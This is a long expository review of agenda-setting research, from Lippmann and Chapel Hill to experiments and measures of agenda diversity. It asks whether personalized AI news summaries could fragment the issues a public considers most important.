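# Agenda Setting When Each Citizen Gets a Personalized AI Summary of the News

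## How news coverage sets the public's priorities

Agenda setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from their opinions about those issues. Communication researchers and political scientists have studied it since the early 1970s, mostly by comparing the issues that lead the news with those people name in surveys. The public agenda is the list of issues a population thinks are important, ranked by how many people name each one. Pollsters usually measure it with some version of an old Gallup question: "What is the most important problem facing this country today?" An issue's salience is its prominence in a body of news or in one person's mind. According to the theory, issues that are salient in the news become salient to its audience.

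The founding research on agenda setting dates from a time when most people in a country got much the same news. AI assistants, which use language models to answer questions and write briefings, can now select and summarize the news separately for each user. Whether people who get these summaries will still name the same problems depends first on how news coverage affects people's priorities, and there is half a century of evidence on that question.

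### From Lippmann to Chapel Hill

The starting point is *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*, the opening chapter of *Public Opinion* (1922) by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. It describes an island where English, French and German residents lived together in 1914. A mail steamer called once every sixty days. When it arrived in mid-September, the islanders learned that their countries had been at war for more than six weeks, during which they had gone on treating one another as friends. Lippmann argued that people have to act on a picture of the world because the real world is "altogether too big, too complex, and too fleeting for direct acquaintance." Their picture of public affairs comes largely from the press, which he compared to a restless searchlight that brings one episode after another out of the dark.

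No one tested this for decades. American social scientists in the 1940s looked for the power of propaganda and were surprised to find that it mostly reinforced what people already believed, according to *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982). The political scientist Bernard Cohen suggested in *The Press and Foreign Policy* (1963) that they had looked for the wrong effect. He wrote that the press may often fail to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about.

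Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested that remark during the 1968 presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet settled on a candidate, and asked them to name the issues that concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying (McCombs and Shaw, 1972). The answers fell mainly under five issues: foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. McCombs and Shaw then measured how much attention each issue received in the newspapers, news magazines and network newscasts available in the town. The correlation between the voters' emphasis and the media's was +.967 for major news items and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 is perfect agreement.

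Those figures rest on only five issues and compare the news with the pooled answers of 100 people, so the ranking that matched the news so closely may not have been any single voter's. They also don't show whether the news influenced voters or voters influenced the news. Editors want readers and may cover what readers already worry about, or the news and the public may both respond to the same events, of which there were many in 1968. McCombs and Shaw wrote only that the media "may well determine" the issues of a campaign.

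McCombs's later review, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, counted more than 300 studies and put most of the correlations between news coverage and public priorities at +.50 or higher. In Pamplona, Spain, in 1995, the public's ranking of six concerns correlated with the dominant local newspaper's at +.90. In Buenos Aires, the correlation between voters' priorities and those of five newspapers rose from +.43 in September 1997 to +.80 in October, as an election approached. For a mayoral election in Machida City, Japan, it was +.39 across seven issues. Two random orderings of seven items would reach or exceed that figure about one time in five. Even a high correlation does not establish that coverage set the public's priorities. One of Pamplona residents' two main concerns was urban congestion, which the newspaper's reporters and readers could both have ranked highly because they experienced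 it themselves.

Comparisons over time are somewhat better evidence that coverage affects public concern, since they can show concern rising after coverage does. Iyengar and colleagues cite Michael MacKuen's finding that American concern about civil rights, Vietnam, crime and inflation followed changes in national coverage over two decades. But an event such as a war can increase both coverage and concern. Separating the effect of coverage from the effect of events requires an experiment that changes the news people see while events stay the same.

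### Changing the news on purpose

Iyengar and colleagues varied the news people saw by editing videotaped newscasts. They recruited residents of New Haven, Connecticut, through classified advertisements, paid them $20 each, and told them the study was about how the public evaluates news programs. On the first day, participants filled in a long political questionnaire. On each of the next four days, they came to a converted office at Yale University and watched what they thought was the previous evening's network newscast. The researchers had cut some stories from the middle of the broadcast and inserted real ones from an archive, so that some viewers saw a steady run of stories on one problem and others saw none on it. A day after the last broadcast, everyone answered a second questionnaire.

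In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in American defenses, totaling eighteen minutes, and 15 people saw no defense stories. Among eight national problems, defense rose from sixth to second, behind inflation, in the first group's ranking, while its rank in the other group did not change. The researchers also scored each problem from 4 to 20 by adding up answers to four questions: how important it was, whether government should do more about it, how much the person cared, and how often they talked about it. After adjusting for starting scores, the group that saw the defense stories scored defense about 1.7 points higher than the comparison group did.

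The second experiment, in February 1981, had 44 participants in three groups. Pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw fifteen minutes of stories about it, and defense rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw seventeen minutes. The third group saw the most coverage, eight stories on inflation lasting twenty-one minutes, but its view of inflation did not change. Iyengar and colleagues attributed this to a ceiling effect, since participants had started with an average score of 18.5 out of 20.

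The groups were tiny, and the researchers randomized whole viewing sessions of five to ten people instead of individuals. With so few units, randomization was less likely to produce comparable groups. But three of the four comparisons came out as predicted, and only defense, among the eight problems in the first experiment, changed significantly in importance. That pattern is hard to explain except by the inserted stories.

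The newscasts also had an effect that Iyengar and colleagues called priming, in which coverage of a problem changes how much that problem counts when people judge a leader. Among viewers of the defense stories in the second experiment, ratings of President Carter on defense correlated at .88 with ratings of his overall performance, compared with .53 among the other viewers. Inflation showed a gap in the same direction, .63 against .39, even though coverage had not raised the importance viewers gave it. However, the inflation group had 15 people, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

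An experiment with 72 paid viewers cannot show whether coverage has the same effect on a whole country, where people can ignore the news. King, Schneer and White (2017) spent nearly five years arranging a national test, which they report in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. They persuaded 48 American news outlets, most of them small, to help with the research, and 33 of these took part in the main trial. For each of 35 experiments, the researchers picked one of eleven policy areas, such as immigration, jobs or climate, and two to five outlets agreed to publish stories on a subject within it at the same time. The researchers then found two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and chose at random which week would carry the stories. In the other week, the outlets published as usual. The researchers compared the whole nation across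 the two weeks, so readers could share the articles without invalidating the comparison.

On the first day after publication, Twitter posts in the broad policy area rose by 19.4%. Over the week, the articles produced an average of 13,166 extra posts. That equals 10.4% of a normal week's volume, or 62.7% of a normal day's, which is the figure people usually quote. By the sixth day the effect had almost disappeared. The number of different people posting rose by 23.9% on the first day, so the increase came from more people posting rather than the same people posting more. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and across the country's four regions.

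About three extra articles from outlets of modest size had this effect. The result is the best evidence that news coverage causes a national public to take up a subject, though people can post about water quality without thinking it the country's most important problem, and those who post are only part of the public. King, Schneer and White also had to use stories whose publication could be delayed, in weeks they expected to be quiet. Coverage of a major breaking event might have a larger effect, or might add little to what people would have said anyway.

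The articles also shifted the balance of opinion in the posts by 2.3 percentage points toward the articles' own slant. They may have persuaded people, or different people may simply have spoken up. A later set of experiments supports Cohen's view that persuasion is the harder task. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) showed readers of Focus Online, a large German news site, a copy of its home page with either a true story or a false version of it. Of those who read that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, 68.5% then answered correctly that crime was down, compared with 35.2% of those who read that it had risen. Yet the two groups felt about equally safe walking alone after dark and held about the same views on facial recognition in public places. Experiments on unemployment, energy and the gender pay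 gap gave the same pattern. One brief look at one story is little exposure, and Anand and colleagues did not ask which issues readers thought important. But they did find that news can greatly change beliefs about facts without changing opinions.

### From the newsroom to a person's list of problems

The process begins when journalists choose what to cover. In any week, a few issues receive heavy coverage, some receive a little, and most receive none. McCombs stresses that no one has to intend this pattern, which results from countless daily decisions by many journalists. According to Iyengar and colleagues, organizational routine, internal power struggles and commercial need shape those decisions.

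News outlets also signal a story's importance by how prominently they present it. A newspaper puts the story on the front page under a large headline, and a newscast opens with it or gives it more time. These cues reach even people who take in little else, such as someone who glances at a front page without reading the articles.

News outlets then repeat these cues, and how much repetition it takes depends on what counts as an effect. Stone and McCombs (1981), in *Tracing the Time Lag in Agenda-Setting*, used data from Charlotte and Syracuse to estimate that a topic needs two to six months of coverage before the public ranks it among its top few concerns. The New Haven viewers' priorities shifted within a week, but they saw concentrated coverage and rated problems from a list, whereas a topic in Charlotte had to displace other concerns across a whole city.

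The last step happens inside the person, and researchers have described two routes for it. One is accessibility. A subject that people have met often and recently comes to mind more easily, and when asked for the most important problem, they name one that comes to mind rather than reviewing every problem the country has. Textbook accounts, including Montgomery College's *Agenda Setting Theory*, rely on this route. It requires no change of belief. A respondent who names crime may never have concluded that it matters more than schools, and may simply have heard about crime that morning.

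The other route is a judgment of importance, which the person draws either from the facts in the stories ("the army is short of trained recruits, so this is serious") or from their prominence ("it leads the news every night, so it must matter"). This judgment should last longer after the coverage ends than accessibility does. It also depends on what the person thinks of the source.

The New Haven experiments offer some evidence on which route people take. Viewers who remembered more stories did not change their ratings more (the correlation was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero), which suggests that learning and retaining more about a problem was not what changed their minds. In the second experiment, participants wrote down the thoughts they had had about each story, and those who listed more objections increased their importance ratings less (a correlation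 of –.40). Accessibility alone would not predict that. It also would not easily explain why ratings rose at all, since the questionnaire listed all eight problems and so brought each of them to mind. Iyengar and colleagues concluded that both routes operate, with something close to automatic imprinting among people who know little about politics and deliberation among those who know more. Researchers cannot distinguish the two routes from answers to the open question in a Gallup poll.

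Accessibility depends only on what a person encounters repeatedly, so a personal briefing that returns to one subject every morning should work as well as a front page does. Judging importance from prominence, however, depends on what the reader thinks the selection means. The Dutch study *Hey Google, What is in the News?* distinguishes between trusting an ordinary news site, which means accepting its selection as relevant to the general public, and trusting a personalizing service, which means accepting its selection as relevant to oneself. A reader who understands this has little reason to treat the top item in a personal briefing as a sign of what matters to the country.

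### When the effect is strong and when it fails

Direct experience of an issue competes with the news as a source of information. Shoppers can see for themselves that groceries cost more, but almost everyone relies on reporting to learn about the state of the armed forces. Agenda-setting researchers call issues that people experience directly "obtrusive" and generally expect coverage of them to have weaker effects. The inflation stories in New Haven failed to raise participants' scores, which fits this expectation because the participants were living with rising prices. But Iyengar and colleagues' simpler explanation, that the scores had no room to rise, fits the result equally well.

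Among the issues that people cannot observe for themselves, McCombs gives most weight to need for orientation, the wish to understand an unfamiliar situation. It has two components: how relevant a topic seems to a person, and how uncertain he or she feels about it. People who find a topic irrelevant have a low need. Those who find it relevant but feel they already understand it have a moderate need, and those who find it relevant and feel unsure have a high one. McCombs reports figures for voters in each category, where the effects are correlations between the voters' issue rankings and the media's:

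| Need for orientation | Frequent users of news for political information | Effect of television | Effect of newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | +.05 | +.29 |
| Moderate | 63% | +.41 | +.59 |
| High | 74% | +.55 | +.68 |

The effect climbs much more steeply than news use does, so heavier use alone probably does not account for it.

This only appears to conflict with the New Haven experiments, where the least informed people were the most open to influence and those who followed politics closely disputed what they saw. The experimenters had paid everyone to watch the newscast. Outside a laboratory, many of the people who would resist least have little interest in public affairs and rarely watch the news. The strongest effects should therefore fall on people who care enough to follow the news but know too little to dispute it.

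Heavy coverage also has less effect when people find an issue irrelevant. McCombs's example is the scandal over President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, which American news organizations covered heavily but most of the public did not use to judge his performance as president. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. If researchers can credit coverage when an issue becomes important to the public and blame irrelevance when it doesn't, no result can disprove the theory. Testing it requires measuring relevance beforehand, as the studies of need for orientation do.

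People must also trust the source to some degree. When researchers compared Taipei voters' descriptions of three candidates for mayor with those in local news coverage, they found correlations between +.59 and +.75 for two newspapers and no significant correlations for television. The government and the ruling party then controlled all three television stations, and McCombs thinks the voters discounted them for that reason. In *Hey Google, What is in the News?*, 352 people in the Netherlands listed the most important issues each day for a week in October 2021. Those who trusted their main news channel, and those who paid more attention to the news on it, were more likely to agree with others about which issues mattered. Attention here means mental effort rather than exposure, since people can have the radio on without listening. The survey cannot show that trust or attention caused the agreement,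 because the participants had picked their own channels.

The strength of agenda setting also differs between countries. *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country* (University of Kansas, 2018) summarizes a comparison of 16 nations on five continents by Hong Tien Vu and two colleagues. They found that the effect varied with people's age, education, political ideology and place of residence, and with a country's economic development and media freedom. Correlations from Chapel Hill or Pamplona therefore don't reliably predict the size of the effect elsewhere.

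### Which aspects of an issue stand out

Besides drawing attention to an issue, coverage influences which aspects of it stand out, an effect researchers call attribute agenda setting. Reports on immigration can focus on border crossings, labor shortages or asylum courts, so two people who both name immigration as the top problem may have quite different things in mind. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) note in *Agenda-Setting Research* that studying this effect brought the field closer to research on framing, the study of how journalists present an issue.

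These studies use the Chapel Hill method but compare aspects of a subject instead of issues. McCombs cites a correlation of +.78 between the emphasis that Japanese newspapers gave to eight aspects of the global environment and the emphasis that Tokyo residents gave them, and one of +.71 for six aspects of a plan to build a large artificial lake in Indiana. The most informative case shows change over time. In early January 1976, *Newsweek* published sketches of the 11 contenders for the Democratic presidential nomination. The correlation between those sketches and New York Democrats' descriptions of the candidates was +.64 in mid-February and +.83 in late March. Because the sketches came first, an editor's wish to please readers cannot explain why voters' descriptions moved toward them. But voters may have learned from the candidates themselves, whom *Newsweek* had presumably described with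 some accuracy.

Attribute agenda setting blurs Cohen's distinction between what to think about and what to think. Someone who thinks of a lake project mainly as a source of jobs has already begun to form an opinion of it. Similarly, two people who read AI summaries of the same story could come away with different problems in mind if one summary leads with the cost of a policy and the other with the people it affects.

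### Copying between outlets

Readers of different newspapers can end up with similar priorities because journalists watch one another. A story that one outlet breaks soon appears in the others, and reporters on the same beat write about the same subjects. Journalists call this pack journalism, and researchers call the influence of outlets on one another's choice of issues intermedia agenda setting. King, Schneer and White had several outlets publish together in their trial to reproduce pack journalism, so they measured the effect of a small group and learned little about what one outlet could do alone.

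News outlets continued to influence one another's agendas after the era of three networks. *Networks, Big Data, and Intermedia Agenda Setting* (Vargo and Guo, 2017) analyzed American online news from all of 2015 and found that outlets had very similar agendas and that influence ran in both directions between them. The leaders had changed, however, and *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* were more likely to follow online partisan sites than to lead them. More outlets therefore do not by themselves produce more agendas, although they can change who starts a story.

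According to Shehata and Strömbäck (2013), in *Not (Yet) a New Era of Minimal Effects*, the classic research assumed that people got their news from a limited number of outlets and that those outlets covered much the same issues. A common public agenda has needed both conditions, and copying among outlets supplies only the second. When both held, it made little difference which newspaper a person read or which network they watched.

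Suppose that heavy coverage of an issue raises by ten percentage points the chance that a person who sees it will name that issue as the country's main problem. If 1,000 people all see heavy coverage of housing, about 100 more of them name housing, which is enough to reorder a national ranking of issues. Now divide the same 1,000 people into ten equal groups and show each group heavy coverage of a different issue. Each issue gains about ten people, and the ranking hardly changes, even though the coverage influenced each person as strongly as before. Shehata and Strömbäck distinguish between these individual and aggregate effects to test whether a wider choice of media has weakened agenda setting, a dispute that began with cable television and the web.

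Similar coverage can exist without wide exposure, and vice versa. If newsrooms all lead with housing while half the country watches films, much of the public never sees the agenda the outlets share. If everyone follows the news every day through services that pick different stories for each person, even attentive citizens will have little coverage in common.

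## How to measure whether people share an agenda

A survey can show which issues people think are important, and a comparison of newspapers, feeds or AI answers can show which news reached them, but neither can replace the other. Lycarião (2024), in *Disentangling Public Sphere Fragmentation From Media Choice Expansion*, criticizes research that treats a growing choice of media as proof that the public has fragmented. Audience fragmentation, the spread of audiences over many different sources, may or may not lead to agenda fragmentation, the divergence of people's issue priorities. People who follow entirely different outlets can still name the same problems, so researchers have to measure priorities directly, usually with the most-important-problem question.

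### The most-important-problem question

George Gallup developed the "most important problem" question in the 1930s. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) reports that pollsters had asked Americans some version of it in more than 450 surveys since 1950. People answer in their own words, so the pollster can't suggest an issue or leave one off a list. The wording has stayed nearly the same, so answers can be compared across decades. *From Public to Publics* (Cavari and Freedman, 2019) uses 815,680 answers from Americans in 580 surveys between 1947 and 2015.

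That stability matters because changes in wording produce very different agendas. In September 2009, Yeager and colleagues randomly assigned 906 American adults to one of four versions of the question and recorded the first problem each person mentioned:

| Version of the question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
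| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world, assuming no one acts to stop it | 10% | 25% |

The traditional question is about one country at one moment, so people rarely name slow or global problems. A researcher can accept this when tracking answers to one question over time, but not when comparing answers to different questions. The polling company YouGov, for instance, asks which issue on a list is most important "for you", and in June 2025 it changed how it presents the list. A jump in its figures at that date might be due to the new presentation rather than a change in the public's priorities.

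Coding, the sorting of thousands of open-ended answers into categories, causes similar problems. Cavari and Freedman found that some surveys gave high taxes their own category, while others grouped them with inflation or the cost of living. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* counted only answers with exactly matching words, which is partly why its percentages are low. Gallup's broader categories can make the same public look much more united.

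Answers to the question also mix how much an issue matters with how badly things are going. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, treats the importance of a problem as the weight a person gives the issue multiplied by the gap between what they want and what they are getting. The person then names the issue with the highest product. Suppose someone gives health care a weight of 0.6 and inflation 0.4, and rates the gaps at 2 and 4. The products are 1.2 and 1.6, so this person names inflation despite caring more about health care. If the gap for inflation falls to 2, its product falls to 0.8 and the person names health care instead, although nothing about health care has changed.

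Asking people to name the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" makes little difference. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that answers to both questions mostly reflect how bad things are. A recession can therefore make people seem to share more of an agenda, regardless of how they get their news.

### Turning answers into a measure of agreement

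The simplest measure of agreement is the chance that two people picked at random name the same issue. If a share p₁ of the public names the first issue, both people name it with probability p₁ × p₁. Adding up the same product for every issue gives:

chance of a match = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

If 50% of people name the economy, 30% migration and 20% health care, the chance that two randomly chosen people name the same issue is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The effective number of issues is one divided by this sum, here about 2.6, so the agenda is as spread out as if 2.6 issues had equal shares. Both numbers depend on how coders group answers into issues. If coders split the economy into jobs and prices, with 25% each, the chance of a match drops to 0.255 and the effective number rises to 3.9, even though people gave the same answers.

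The shares must add up to one. When a survey accepts several answers per person, analysts can divide each issue's mentions by all mentions, but the sum of the squared shares then gives the chance that two mentions match, not the chance that two people name the same issue. Wlezien also points out that if people start naming more problems overall, an issue's share of mentions falls even when just as many people name it.

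Economists apply the same sum to market shares and call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index. They use percentages instead of fractions, so the index runs up to 10,000. For example, shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. In research on news, the shares usually belong to outlets or to the websites that an AI tool cites. A high figure then means that a few sources supply most of the citations, but users may still read different stories.

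Many political scientists prefer entropy, a measure from information theory:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Entropy is zero when everyone names the same issue and rises as answers spread out. In the example it is 1.49, which has no obvious meaning. Camargo, John and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda in Public Opinion and News*, therefore raise 2 to the power of the entropy, which gives 2.8 here, and call the result the effective number of issues. The 2.6 above is described the same way but comes from a different formula, so readers should check which one a study used. Some studies divide entropy by its maximum to get a score between zero and one, but this hides differences in how many issues an agenda contains.

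The two formulas treat small issues differently. Suppose 70% of the public name the economy and 30% name migration, and that 30% then scatters evenly over ten minor issues. The effective number based on squares rises only from 1.7 to 2.0, while the one based on entropy doubles, from 1.8 to 3.7. *The Importance of Attention Diversity and How to Measure It* (Boydstun, Bevan and Thomas, 2014) recommends entropy because it is more sensitive. Entropy may well give better warning if personal summaries first draw people toward minor issues without changing how many name the leading one. The sum of squares is easier to interpret when the question is whether two citizens agree, and "effective number of issues" below refers to the version based on squares.

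Events can change either measure. Camargo and colleagues, using an entropy-based count, found about 12 effective issues in Germany in 2014, out of 15 or 16 categories. The number fell steeply in 2015 as migration came to dominate people's answers.

### Comparing groups

Cavari and Freedman object that most research on public priorities treats a country as a single unit, although people's circumstances give them different concerns. Suppose group A's priorities are split 50, 30 and 20 percent among the economy, migration and health care, and those of group B, which is the same size, are split 20, 30 and 50 percent. The combined average is 35, 30 and 35 percent, which looks like a public with no strong leanings.

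One way to measure the gap is to add up the absolute differences between the groups' shares and halve the total:

gap = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|)

The p's are group A's shares and the q's are group B's. The result is 0.30, so 30% of one group would have to change their answers to make the two distributions identical. Political scientists call this measure the Pedersen index and first used it for shifts in votes between elections. Camargo and colleagues criticize it for giving the same score to one shift of 20 points as to many tiny ones. Surveys produce tiny differences by chance, so the index will show a gap between two small samples of the same public.

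Jensen–Shannon divergence gives less weight to such small differences. It compares each group's shares with the average of the two groups, the m's in this formula:

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

This measure is zero for identical agendas and one for groups with no issue in common. Groups A and B score about 0.10. Camargo and colleagues use a related measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, to track how surprising this month's agenda is given last month's. Kullback–Leibler divergence works less well for comparing groups, because the result depends on which group comes first and becomes infinite if one group names an issue that the other never does.

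A more intuitive check is the probability that a member of A and a member of B name the same issue, p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ. That probability is 0.29, compared with 0.38 for two members of the same group.

Lycarião is more concerned with whether any issue gathers enough people to put pressure on a government. He uses a threshold from W. Russell Neuman, who suggested that an issue becomes a public matter only once about 10% of the population considers it among the most important. Researchers can count the issues above that threshold. If twenty issues had 5% each, none would reach it. The threshold is a rule of thumb, but politicians respond to blocs of people, which average agreement between pairs misses.

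### Why identical totals can hide different publics

All the measures so far start from totals for a country or a group, so they can't show how each person divides their attention. For example, two countries could each give 25% of national attention to each of four issues, so that both have four effective issues. In the first, every citizen divides attention equally among all four. In the second, each quarter of the public follows a different issue and ignores the rest. Any two citizens of the first country share all four issues, while two random citizens of the second have a one-in-four chance of following the same one.

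Geiß, Magin and colleagues make the same distinction about media use in *„Common Meeting Ground” in Gefahr?*. "Fragmentation" can mean that the population as a whole uses a wide spread of sources, or that individuals each specialize in a few. The difference matters for personal summaries because the national totals could be the same whether each reader gets a varied mix or a narrow one.

Researchers can't distinguish the two countries with the standard survey question, which asks each person to name one problem. Citizens who care equally about all four would pick more or less at random, so two of them would match a quarter of the time, as in the divided country. Researchers need several answers from each person. They can then calculate overlap, the share of issues that two people have in common, and average it over all pairs. If two people each list eight issues and have two in common, their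 overlap is 2/8, or 25%. Some studies instead use the Jaccard index, which divides by the number of different issues on the two lists together and gives 2/14, or 14%.

### Issue horizons

Geiß and colleagues used a German diary survey to describe each person's "issue horizon", the range of issues they consider important. Participants named two political issues a day for two weeks, giving up to 28 answers each. *Common Core in Danger?* (2021), an English-language article on the project, divides the horizon into three parts: issue diversity, top issue focus and issue overlap.

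Issue diversity is the number of different issues a person named, divided by 28. Top issue focus is the share of the person's answers that were about the issue named most often in the whole sample. Issue overlap is the average number of issues that the person's list had in common with each other participant's list.

A person who named the sample's top issue in every answer would have a focus of 1 and a diversity of 1/28. That person could talk with almost anyone, but only about one subject. Someone who named 28 different issues would have much more to talk about but might rarely mention what most others considered urgent. Geiß and colleagues therefore favor a balance between diversity and focus over maximizing either.

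The overlap measure can overstate how much people share an agenda. Each shared issue counts once, so two people match on pensions even if one named them on a single day and the other every day, or if they named them a week apart. People who list more issues also match more often by chance. But Geiß and colleagues excluded matches on vague categories such as "local political issues", because two people who gave that answer probably had different towns in mind.

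### How much two personal summaries share

The same reasoning applies to the news people receive. Suppose an AI assistant sends every user a summary of k items. It gives c of them to everyone, as a common core, and draws the other k − c at random for each user from a pool of N further stories. Each story that one reader gets from the pool has a chance of (k − c)/N of also reaching another reader, and there are k − c such stories. Two readers can therefore expect to share:

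shared items = c + (k − c)²/N

With eight items per summary, a pool of 200 stories and no common core, two people would share an average of 64/200, or 0.32, items. About 72% of pairs would have nothing in common that day. With two common items, the average rises to 2 + 36/200 = 2.18, an overlap of 27%, almost all of it from those two items.

Shrinking the pool of stories can raise average overlap almost as much as adding a common core. With no common core and only 32 stories to choose from, two readers would share two items on average. But those items would vary from pair to pair, and each story would reach a quarter of the readers, whereas with the common core two stories reach everyone. We therefore can't tell from average overlap whether a society has any story that nearly all its members know.

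The least realistic part of the model is the random draw, which gives a national election and a village fair the same chance of appearing. Real selections favor prominent stories. If ten big stories each had a 40% chance of appearing in any summary, they would fill four of the eight places on average, and 190 others would compete for the rest. Two readers would then share about 1.7 items on average, even though no one had designed a common core. If readers' draws are independent, the purely random case gives the lowest possible average number of shared items.

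Personalization can also sort readers into clusters without changing that average. Suppose the 200 stories fall into four interest areas of 50, and each reader draws all eight items from one area, with a quarter of the readers in each. Two readers with the same interest now share 1.28 items on average, and two with different interests share none. The average over all pairs is still 0.32. This is the four-issue problem again, and the remedy is to report overlap within and between groups as well as the overall mean.

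The model also assumes that people read every item and get no other news. Skipping items reduces what they have in common, while television, friends and colleagues add to it. Agenda setting concerns issues, but the model counts stories, and two readers whose summaries have no story in common may both have read about housing.

### Source, topic, event and framing

That last possibility shows why any figure for overlap depends on what counts as a match. Studies of news use at least four levels:

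| Level | Two people match when | They may still |
|---|---|---|
| Source | they read the same newspaper | have read about different subjects |
| Topic | they both read about housing | have read about different cities or laws |
| Event | they both read about the same vote on rent control | have learned different things about it |
| Framing | both accounts stress what the vote means for tenants | disagree about the law |

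Sources are the easiest to compare, since a program can check whether two AI answers link to the same websites, but they are a poor guide to a shared agenda. A large newspaper covers hundreds of subjects, so two answers can link to the same one but cover different subjects. Newsrooms also copy one another, so two people can learn of the same event from outlets that have no readers in common. Comparing events is harder, because someone has to decide which articles describe the same event.

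Most-important-problem surveys measure agreement on topics, the level at which most agenda-setting research works. Agreement is easy to find when topics are broad, so a study may report that personal summaries agree closely only because they all contain something about the economy. Framing is the hardest level to measure, although Boydstun and colleagues note that the formulas for diversity work for frames within a debate as well as for issues on an agenda. For frames, the formulas use the share of each aspect of the subject, such as cost, fairness or safety.

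Participants in the German diaries sometimes named the same topic but saw different problems. The top issue was the refugee crisis, a cluster of 20 separate issues that included domestic security. Some participants who raised security feared terrorism or crime linked to the arrival of refugees, while others meant the rise in violence by right-wing extremists. Both answers counted as the same issue in the measure of top issue focus.

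## Public priorities from network television to the web

For decades, Americans had little to choose from on early-evening television. The three national networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, broadcast their newscasts at about the same time, and many people watched only because they were waiting for the next program. Researchers call this incidental exposure, which means coming across news without looking for it. As a result, people with little interest in politics heard about the same few issues each night as people who followed it closely.

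Even interested viewers of network news saw stories they would not have chosen. Wagner (2023), in *The effect of selective exposure on agenda diversity*, gives the example of a businessperson who wanted economic news during the Vietnam War and had to sit through the war report to get it. Someone with the same interests today can read about taxes and skip the war in Ukraine.

### When viewers could leave

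In the article *News vs. Entertainment* (2005) and the book *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Markus Prior argued that cable television and the internet could widen the gap in news consumption between people who like news and people who prefer entertainment, even if no one's tastes changed. People who mildly preferred entertainment used to watch the news because nothing else was on. With dozens of channels, they watch a film instead, while people who like news can watch it all day. Total news consumption may therefore stay about the same.

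For the article, Prior surveyed 2,358 Americans, measured how strongly each preferred entertainment to news, and compared people who had cable or internet access with people who had neither. The more choice people had, the better their preference predicted how much they knew about politics and whether they voted. People who paid for cable or an internet connection in the early 2000s may have differed from others in ways the survey missed. Prior did not study which problems people thought most important.

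A shrinking news audience can change the public's priorities even if the newscasts stay the same and influence each viewer as much as before. Suppose that 30% of people who watch the news name its lead issue as the country's main problem, compared with 15% of people who don't watch. If 80% of the public watches, 27% of all people name that issue. If the audience shrinks to 50% of the public, the figure falls to 22.5%.

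### Audiences and coverage still overlapped

More channels can also divide priorities among people who keep following the news, but only if those people use different outlets and find different issues there. James Webster and Thomas Ksiazek tested the first condition in *The Dynamics of Audience Fragmentation* (2012). Ratings show how many people each outlet reaches, but they can't show whether the public has split into separate groups, because the same person may belong to many audiences. Webster and Ksiazek therefore used Nielsen data on television and internet use to measure how much of their audience each pair of outlets shared. Across 236 outlets, they found extremely high overlap and little sign of isolated groups loyal to a few favorites.

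This evidence is about outlets, many of which offer mainly entertainment. Two people can both watch NBC, one for the news and the other for football, so high overlap is compatible with Prior's account. But the overlap does count against the view that the public is divided into completely separate audiences.

Gruszczynski (2020), in *How Media Storms and Topic Diversity Influence Agenda Fragmentation*, compared the issues that American television news outlets covered from 2007 to mid-2012. He calculated the share of airtime that the three broadcast networks, Fox News, and a liberal group of CNN and MSNBC gave to each of 24 topics in every seven-day period. The median correlation was .86 between Fox News and the liberal channels, .83 between the liberal channels and the networks, and .76 between Fox News and the networks. Channels with opposite politics therefore usually divided their time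 among topics in much the same way.

The agreement ranged from almost zero in some weeks to .99 in others. It was highest in the second half of 2008, when the financial crisis coincided with a presidential election, and rose again around the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011. Gruszczynski argues that a big event leaves outlets little time for anything else, whereas in quiet weeks they can cater to their own audiences. Agreement was also much closer on topics that at times received heavy coverage, such as elections, disasters and the economy, than on education or transportation.

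Outlets also imitate one another, and the older networks may still have had the most influence. A "media storm" is a sudden surge of coverage that lasts. Gruszczynski counted one when attention to a topic jumped by 150% in a day and the topic filled at least a fifth of an outlet's airtime. Storms on the broadcast networks were associated with closer agreement between the networks and both kinds of cable channel, but storms on cable were not. This pattern differs from Vargo and Guo's finding that partisan sites often led the major newspapers online. The networks may have had storms only when an event was too big for anyone to ignore, so the pattern doesn't prove that cable copied them.

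These correlations overstate how much viewers' news overlapped. Two channels that each spend 60% of their time on an election will have strongly correlated agendas even if the rest of their coverage differs. The topics are also broad, but so are the categories in most-important-problem surveys, and at that level of detail cable did not offer viewers a very different list of issues.

### What Americans named as the top problem

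Over the same decades, Americans' answers to the most-important-problem question did become more varied. Maxwell McCombs and Jian-Hua Zhu found growing diversity between 1954 and 1994. In *A Nation Fragmented* (2019), which covers 1975 to 2014, Jill Edy and Patrick Meirick concluded that Americans agreed less about the country's main problems than they had in the heyday of broadcast news. According to Camargo and colleagues, Edy and Meirick also found that issues moved on and off the agenda at about the same speed as before, so faster turnover is unlikely to explain the wider spread of concerns.

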